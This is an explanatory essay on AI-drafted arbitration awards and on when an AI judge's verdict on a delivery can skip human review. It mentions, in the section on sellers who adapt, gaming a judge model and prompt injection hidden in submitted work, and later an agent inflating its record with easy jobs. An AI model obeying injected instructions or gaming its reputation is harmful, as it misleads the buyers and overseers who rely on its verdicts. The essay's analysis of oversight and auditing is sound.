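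In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US arbitration provider, introduced an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes. The software drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it.

### From claim to award

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set the deadlines, and the association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the software's part. Together they give this sequence:

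1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the procedure.
2. Both sides submit arguments and evidence. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The software writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both parties can comment.
4. The human arbitrator reads this account and the comments, then edits the software's summaries of the key issues.
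5. The software analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

The parties never see the analysis or the draft, only the signed award.

The association says on its website that the software doesn't decide cases on its own. Under the rules, however, both parties consent to have the software make "a preliminary decision", so how much the human arbitrator decides depends on how thoroughly they review it. The software also selects that arbitrator from the association's existing roster, but the rules don't specify how. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the software picks another.

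### Why construction disputes came first

At launch the procedure covered only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) gives a limit of $25,000 per claim. The association has since added commercial cases, apparently after mid-May 2026, when lawyers were still describing the tool as limited to construction. It planned to add insurance disputes between healthcare providers and the companies that pay them next.

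Construction suited a first attempt because builders and owners keep extensive records, such as contracts, schedules and invoices. The association also had more than 1,500 past construction awards to train the software on. With no live witnesses, nobody has to judge a person's honesty from their manner. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published shortly before the launch, the association answered "Not yet" when asked if the tool suited complex or subjective cases.

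Both parties must also agree to use the procedure. An existing contract that names the association's ordinary rules isn't enough, and if either party refuses, the dispute goes to conventional arbitration. Requiring consent makes the procedure easier to defend but limits its use, because once a dispute has begun, a party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster one.

Restricting a case to documents doesn't remove the subjective questions. Suppose a contractor lays a concrete floor in a small warehouse and claims $20,000 in unpaid fees. The contract required the contractor to pour the concrete by 1 May, with a $200 deduction for each day of delay, and to leave a "workmanlike" finish. The owner says the contractor poured it on 6 May and left the surface so blotchy and marked by trowels that repairs will cost $9,000.

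The concrete supplier's delivery tickets settle the date, and the five days' delay costs the contractor $1,000. The finish determines whether the contractor receives $10,000, $19,000 or something in between, and the evidence is photographs and letters from two builders who disagree. If the contract had set a flatness limit, someone could have measured the floor against it, but a measurement wouldn't show how much blotchiness a competent contractor would leave. A draft award may sound equally confident about both findings, although the arbitrator can check the date in a minute and has to form an opinion about the finish.

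### Figures from before the first award

The association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% sooner than in conventional documents-only cases. It published nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. As of March 2026 the tool hadn't produced any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), and the association doesn't appear to have published how many real cases have finished since.

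The association also told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. At the midpoints, that would save about 44% of the time, roughly twice the advertised saving. But if both sides use all the time the rules allow, the deadlines add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, excluding the time for comments on the case summary. The shorter estimate must be based either on the parties filing early or on counting from a later date.

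A party that wants only a prediction can use the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March. The simulator applies the same AI reasoning to one side's submissions and produces a non-binding simulated decision.

### Where the law requires a person

Some laws require a human arbitrator. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator (Mayer Brown, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, 2026). US law is less clear because Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925, before AI existed. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that courts might not enforce an award that no human had signed off on. In January 2026, California's Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

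Outside arbitration, the best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

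A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when an employee's only role is to click "approve". In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An AI-drafted award about an individual might also count if the arbitrator relied on it as heavily, though the SCHUFA case concerned credit.

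The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would let a company rely on Article 22's contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. Britain went further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Companies there can automate most significant decisions as long as they inform the person affected and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

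Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to decide user complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. Users can complain when a platform removes their content, suspends their account or restricts their payments because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. Someone who reported content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Software can still make the original decision, and most small companies are exempt.

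Most ordinary commercial verdicts fall outside both rules. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it doesn't help a company whose payment for 200 seals is on hold, or a company whose agent loses an escrow payment. A diner refused a refund for a spilled curry is an individual, but the effect is probably too small for Article 22 to apply. A freelancer who loses several months' income because of a judge model's verdict would have a much stronger claim. The Digital Services Act also protects businesses, so a printer could use it to contest the suspension of its marketplace account. The Act wouldn't cover a customer's complaint that the printer's brochures were dull, because the platform hasn't restricted anything.

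### Whether reviewers correct the draft

A Quebec arbitration shows that a person can sign an award without reviewing what an AI tool added to it. A care provider and its representative association had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. In August 2025 the sole arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal authority in the award was fictitious, including three court decisions and a scholarly article. The arbitrator said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he didn't check.

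The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. As Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains, the court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide. It didn't forbid AI assistance, and it accepted that an award could survive minor errors, but it annulled this one because the invented authorities were central to the reasoning.

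Anyone with a legal database can find out that a court decision doesn't exist. It would be much harder to show that an arbitrator had accepted a plausible but mistaken opinion about a concrete floor. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the same problem of how anyone could tell, without an obvious fabrication, that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI.

The association could measure this, since it has both the drafts and the signed awards, but it doesn't appear to have published how often arbitrators make changes. That figure would be hard to interpret on its own. If arbitrators changed the outcome in 5 of 100 cases, they might have corrected all of the software's mistakes or only 5 of 20. To find out which, the association could plant known errors in test drafts and count how many the arbitrators found. It could also have other arbitrators decide the same cases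 without a draft.

In a similar test in medicine in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists saw 40 more mammograms, and the suggestions for 12 of these were wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

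An earlier review by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, bad advice would raise that to about 25. An arbitrator has more time than a radiologist and can read the parties' own submissions, but a draft award comes with reasons, which may make a mistake more persuasive than a bare suggestion.

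People sometimes notice when software is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the software to show incorrect risk scores for some children. The staff were more likely to go against its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They also had information from the call and other records, so they weren't relying on the software alone.

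The result was less encouraging in Polish job centres, where from 2014 software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may have been right about what help most people needed, but it seems unlikely to have been wrong so rarely, given that it relied on a short questionnaire.

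These studies suggest that reviewers do better when they have independent information and form a view before they see the machine's answer. The AI Arbitrator process partly meets these conditions. The human arbitrator edits the key issues before the software drafts an award, and the parties can point out mistakes in the software's account of their case. But the human arbitrator starts from summaries written by the software. The award is also due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, so an arbitrator who wants to read the whole file must do so quickly.

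### What a named person adds

Defenders of the signature can reply that it is valuable even if the arbitrator rarely changes a draft. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* argues that software lacks the professional responsibility and institutional accountability of a human arbitrator. A human arbitrator must disclose any relationship with the parties, and the association can remove an arbitrator who is biased or careless. A party that suspects misconduct knows whose conduct to challenge. The Quebec claimants got a new hearing because there was an arbitrator they could hold to the duty to decide personally.

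This is a good argument for naming someone, but the accountability is limited. Under the association's rules, neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for any mistake connected with the case, and the parties agree not to call the arbitrator to testify about the case. After signing, the arbitrator can correct a typing or arithmetic error but can't reconsider the decision. The rules provide no appeal on the merits.

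Courts also offer only a narrow remedy. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that US courts can set aside an award if the arbitrator showed bias, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to set an award aside. According to Mayer Brown, a challenge in England may fail if the outcome would have been the same without the false citations.

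In the warehouse dispute, the owner could object to an arbitrator who turned out to be the contractor's former business partner. If the arbitrator instead approved a mistaken draft about the trowel marks without looking at the photographs, the owner would probably never find out.

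## When an agent's verdict can stand without human review

Many exchanges are worth less than it would cost to have a person check the verdict. Where the law doesn't require a human decision, the agent's operator can compare the likely cost of the agent's mistakes with the cost of a review.

### A rule for skipping the review

Suppose an agent has judged a delivery, and the buyer can either act on the verdict immediately or have a person review it first. The choice depends on seven quantities:

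- *q* is the share of deliveries that are bad.
- *m* is the chance that the agent accepts a bad delivery.
- *f* is the chance that the agent rejects a good one.
- *A* is the cost of accepting a bad delivery.
- *R* is the cost of rejecting a good one.
- *c* is the cost of having a person review one verdict.
- *H* is the average loss per delivery from the mistakes that remain after the review.

The buyer should skip the review when

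*q·m·A* + (1 − *q*)·*f·R* < *c* + *H*.

The left side is the average loss per delivery if the agent's verdict stands. Its first part comes from false acceptances and its second from false rejections. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the losses from mistakes the reviewer makes or fails to correct.

Here is the rule applied to two purchases, with invented figures:

| | $5 data lookup | $5,000 design job |
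|---|---|---|
| *q* | 5% | 30% |
| *m* | 10% | 35% |
| *f* | 2% | 10% |
| *A* | $20 | $5,000 |
| *R* | $5 | $2,000 |
| Average loss without review | $0.20 | $665 |
| *c* | $4 | $150 |
| *H* | $0.05 | $145 |
| Average cost with review | $4.05 | $295 |

The lookup might be for a supplier's registered address. A review would cost about 20 times as much as the mistakes it could prevent. Even if the agent accepted every wrong address, the average loss would be only about $1.10. The design job needs a review, which saves an average of $370. The *H* for the design job assumes that the reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of bad designs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones.

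The price of a purchase can be a poor guide to *A*. If the buyer sends $10,000 of equipment to a wrong address and never gets it back, the average loss from unreviewed lookups rises to about $50. A reviewer who missed 1% of the wrong addresses would cut that to about $9, including the $4 fee.

The review is also worth paying for only if the reviewer judges better than the agent, and for a design that reviewer is usually the client. If a stranger can predict the client's opinion no better than the agent can, *H* equals the left side of the rule and the review only adds *c*.

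### Refund windows and sellers who adapt

A refund window lowers *A* because the buyer can recover some of the money after a false acceptance. If the design client can expect to recover 90% of the loss, *A* falls from $5,000 to $500, and the average loss without review falls to $192.50. *H* falls too, because the refund also covers the reviewer's false acceptances, but the cost with review is $227.50, so skipping the review is slightly cheaper. If the client could recover only 80%, the review would still save $10.

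A two-week window probably gives the buyer enough time to notice a missing file, but not to discover that a font has no commercial licence. A refund also doesn't help a seller whose good work the agent rejects. Letting the seller resubmit would lower *R*.

Sellers may change their behaviour once they know nobody reviews the verdicts. Careless work becomes more profitable, which raises *q*. Sellers also learn what the agent approves, perhaps by testing their work on a similar model, which raises *m*. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a more direct attack called prompt injection, in which the seller hides text in the work that the judge model treats as instructions.

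If *q* rises to 50% and *m* to 70% with the 90% refund in place, the average loss is $275 without review and $212.50 with it, so the buyer needs the reviewer again.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful when it becomes a target. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the same warning to AI systems that developers have optimised for a benchmark. Buyers therefore need to estimate *q* and *m* from recent deliveries. These estimates can go out of date even if nobody is trying to cheat. The Remote Labor Index's judge, for example, became outdated when newer models' work arrived.

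### Splitting a job until a machine can check it

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

Suppose the $5,000 job is to design a logo, a menu template and a ten-page style guide for a restaurant. A program can check that the logo file opens, the menu fits on A4 paper and the guide has ten pages, but not whether the logo suits the restaurant. Splitting that question into colours, shapes and fonts produces more things to measure, but a logo could score well on all of them and still look wrong to the owner. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by letting the agent assign some parts to people.

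The owner then has only one question to answer, which might reduce *c* from $150 to $50. With the original *q* and *m* and the 90% refund, the cost with review falls to $127.50, less than the $192.50 loss without it. Decomposition can therefore justify more human review by making each review cheaper.

The work can also fail as a whole even if every part passes. The logo and the menu might each meet their specifications while the menu shows an earlier version of the logo. Xu and colleagues describe an assignment that produces a workbook, a report and changes to business records, which may all have to agree. The buyer can add a program that checks the figures in the report against those in the workbook. It is harder to write a check for a style guide whose pages are each attractive but look like the work of three different designers.

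Paying for each part separately makes this problem worse, because the client may have paid for everything before discovering that the parts don't fit together. The client could instead hold back some of the payment until someone has judged the complete work.

Errors also add up across checks. If a job has to pass 20 independent checks, and each wrongly rejects 1% of good parts, the chance that a flawless job fails at least one is

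1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

### Whether checklists help

A checklist splits the judgement, rather than the work itself, into smaller questions. NIST (2026) describes "measurement probes" in which a judge model with strict scoring instructions checks each claim in an AI system's output separately against its cited source. A market report could pass every such check and still leave out the client's biggest competitor.

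Evidence is mixed on whether checklists bring judge models closer to experts. In 2025, Momoka Furuhashi and colleagues compared models' judgements with human ratings, with and without automatically written checklists. The checklists tended to help when a model compared two answers and used checklists only for some questions. They helped less consistently when the model scored a single answer, which is closer to deciding whether to accept a delivery.

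OpenAI's HealthBench, also from 2025, scores chatbots' medical answers against criteria written by physicians. When a model judged whether an answer met a given criterion, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for individual criteria, but it doesn't show that the combined score would match a physician's overall verdict on the answer.

RAND, a research organisation, reports that existing judge models are biased and out of line with experts on open-ended tasks scored with written criteria, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. The Remote Labor Index also abandoned detailed checklists. Direct tests from 2026 are scarce.

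If a buyer scores work by the share of items it satisfies, a menu with the wrong prices could satisfy 19 of 20 and score 95%. Work that fails an essential item needs to fail overall, as it does in FrontierCode.

### NIST's draft on suitable tasks

On 30 January 2026 NIST released draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less effective where the evaluation is subjective, the task keeps changing or a person takes part.

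The guidance concerns tests of AI systems, so it doesn't cover when a buyer should release a payment, but the same distinctions are useful for that decision. Counting seals in a crate meets all three conditions, while judging whether an advertising slogan is funny probably meets none, since tastes change and jokes become less funny with repetition. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that these tests can't meet every objective.

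Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. It also calls for tests to repeat each task, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. A buyer could assign the tasks an agent is known to fail to a person, but only if the failures are consistent.

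In July, guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, did not cover tests of AI agents and referred readers to other sources, including NIST's draft.

### Deciding only when the judge is confident

A buyer can also let the agent decide the cases it is confident about and escalate the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee, using judge models that chose the better of two texts.

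The method starts with a set of cases that people have already judged, usually 500 in the experiments. The judge model judges each case and gives a confidence score. A program starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the judge's disagreement with people could plausibly exceed the buyer's limit. The judge then decides new cases only if its confidence meets the threshold. Other cases go to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

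Let *λ* be the threshold and *α* the highest rate of disagreement the buyer will tolerate. The guarantee is that

P(the judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

This holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* allows for an unlucky sample of labelled cases. Jung and colleagues set *δ* to 10%.

For example, suppose the judge is confident enough to decide 200 of the 500 labelled cases and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The true disagreement rate could be higher, with an upper limit of about 8.8% at *δ* = 10%. A buyer who tolerates 10% disagreement can use this confidence threshold if the stricter ones also passed, but one who tolerates only 8% needs a stricter threshold.

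Strict limits on disagreement require many labelled cases. To show with 90% confidence that the disagreement rate is no more than 1%, a buyer needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.1, so the judge must decide at least 230 labelled cases without a disagreement.

The method also needs a good measure of confidence. When Jung and colleagues asked models directly how sure they were, the models were overconfident. They got a better measure by showing the model examples of several people's past choices, having it imitate each person and measuring how often the imitations agreed. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models and similarly found that most agents couldn't tell which tasks they would fail. An agent's request for help is therefore a poor basis for escalating to a human unless someone has checked such requests against labelled cases.

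In a test on chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, Jung and colleagues' system decided 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 repeated trials. In a test on summaries with a target of 90%, it decided 56% of the cases. The models tested are now old, and newer ones could probably decide more.

People also disagreed more about the cases the system left undecided. On average, 82% chose the more popular answer in those cases, compared with 90% in the cases it decided. Escalating an undecided case to a random reviewer may just add another opinion.

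Like any overall agreement rate, the guarantee covers all the judge's decisions together, so a judge can meet it even if many of its acceptances are wrong. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid paying for bad work should set a separate threshold for acceptances.

### Later versions of the method

*SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate when a model compares two answers, and allows for the model's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Earlier guarantees covered only comparisons between two options, according to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), but a buyer usually has just one delivery to judge.

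*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) comes closer to the buyer's situation because its judge decides whether a single factual answer is correct. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it leaves the case for a person. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, one judge settled about 45% of the questions in a trivia test without searching.

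The researchers didn't have people review the remaining cases, so the study doesn't measure *c* or *H*. Their proof also assumes that the two confidence thresholds were fixed in advance, but the main method tries many pairs on the labelled cases and keeps the one that lets the judge decide most often. This makes it more likely that the chosen pair did well by luck. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search and would be safer for payments.

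Searching the web would help an agent check a supplier's address. It wouldn't help with the restaurant's logo.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

All these guarantees require the labelled cases and the new ones to be independent random samples from the same source. A judge calibrated on logos made by human designers has no guarantee for logos from a new image generator.

Jung and colleagues tested one such change with labelled answers from one group of chatbots and new answers from another. Their system still met its target more than 90% of the time, though it decided slightly fewer cases. But the new answers were not written to fool the judge, as a seller's might be.

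Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tried other changes, including new subjects, reworded options and questions with no correct option. They note that no guarantee is possible for a kind of change the system hasn't seen. The error rate exceeded their 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with their better confidence score, and in 5 to 15 with a simpler one. They used small models, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial judge.

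A shift in the mix of verdicts was also a useful warning sign. Comparing the recent mix with the usual one detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how often each answer was correct. Other detectors had missed these changes.

Tracking the agent's acceptance rate would help a buyer notice a rise in *q*, the share of deliveries that are bad. Suppose *q* is 5%, and the agent rejects 5% of good deliveries and accepts 10% of bad ones (*m*). It accepts about 91% of all deliveries. If *q* rises to 20%, the acceptance rate falls to 78%, which is easy to spot. But if *q* stays at 5% and sellers learn to fool the agent, raising *m* to 60%, the acceptance rate only rises to 93%. Someone has to inspect accepted deliveries to notice that change.

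### Audits, caps and permissions

In a random audit, a person checks a sample of the agent's verdicts, including the confident ones. Reviewing only escalated cases would never reveal confident mistakes. If an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 acceptances and finds four bad deliveries, the best estimate is that 8% of the acceptances are false, but the true figure could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. A small audit can show that a judge has gone badly wrong, but distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes a larger sample.

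The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, needed such checks when it tested whether AI models steered home buyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual checks of the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. The letter also warns that a supplier may withdraw the judge model. A buyer who switches to another judge model has to estimate *m* and *f* again.

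A value cap limits the price an agent can approve alone. Suppose a false acceptance costs the buyer the full price *P*, false rejections cost almost nothing, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes charges $10. With *q* = 5% and *m* = 10%, the buyer should skip the review only when

0.05 × 0.10 × *P* < $10,

so the cap is $2,000. If *m* rises to 40%, it falls to $500. The buyer should also cap the monthly total for each seller, because a dishonest seller could split a $5,000 order into ten smaller ones. Contract-first decomposition could cause the same problem unintentionally.

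Tomašev and colleagues would give unproven agents low caps and mandatory oversight, relax both as the agents build a good record, and automatically withdraw an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops. They acknowledge that an agent could build its record by taking only easy jobs. A buyer can guard against this by counting only jobs similar to the one being assigned, so that a hundred good data lookups don't qualify an agent to approve a $5,000 design.

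An agent's permissions would also depend on the task. It could have standing permission for routine, reversible work, but in areas such as health care it would get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate.

Sending more cases to people doesn't always make the process safer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought. When that happens, *H* in the rule rises, and the buyer pays for reviews that catch very little.

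### What silence does

Every system also needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. Fin, ERC-8183 and UMA have quite different ones:

| | Who is silent | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer | 24 hours after Fin's last answer | The seller gets paid |
| ERC-8183 | The evaluator | Until the job's deadline | The client can reclaim the money |
| UMA | Anyone who could object | Two hours | The proposed answer becomes final |

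Silence can therefore cause false acceptances at Fin, false rejections under ERC-8183 and either at UMA, depending on what the proposer got wrong.

Silence is good evidence only if a dissatisfied person would usually object. Let *s* be the chance that someone objects to a bad delivery, and assume nobody objects to a good one. Among the deliveries that draw no objection, the share that are bad is

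*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*).

If 20% of deliveries are bad and buyers object to 90% of the bad ones, only 2.4% of the deliveries with no objection are bad. If buyers object to 20% of the bad ones, that share rises to 16.7%.

Fin's customers have little reason to object, since the business pays the bill. Under ERC-8183, a client who acts as its own evaluator gains by staying silent. UMA's advantage is that traders with money at stake may be watching, though two hours is a short time to object.

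For subjective work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a process like UMA's, in which the seller gets paid unless the client posts a bond and objects in time. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides. The bond can't be too large relative to the payment, because nobody would risk $750 to recover $5.

For the data lookup, paying after a few days of silence is reasonable because a mistake costs little. For the design job, a client on holiday could lose $5,000 that way, while an automatic refund could leave the designer unpaid for weeks of good work. The contract could instead send the case to a named person if the client hasn't answered by the deadline.
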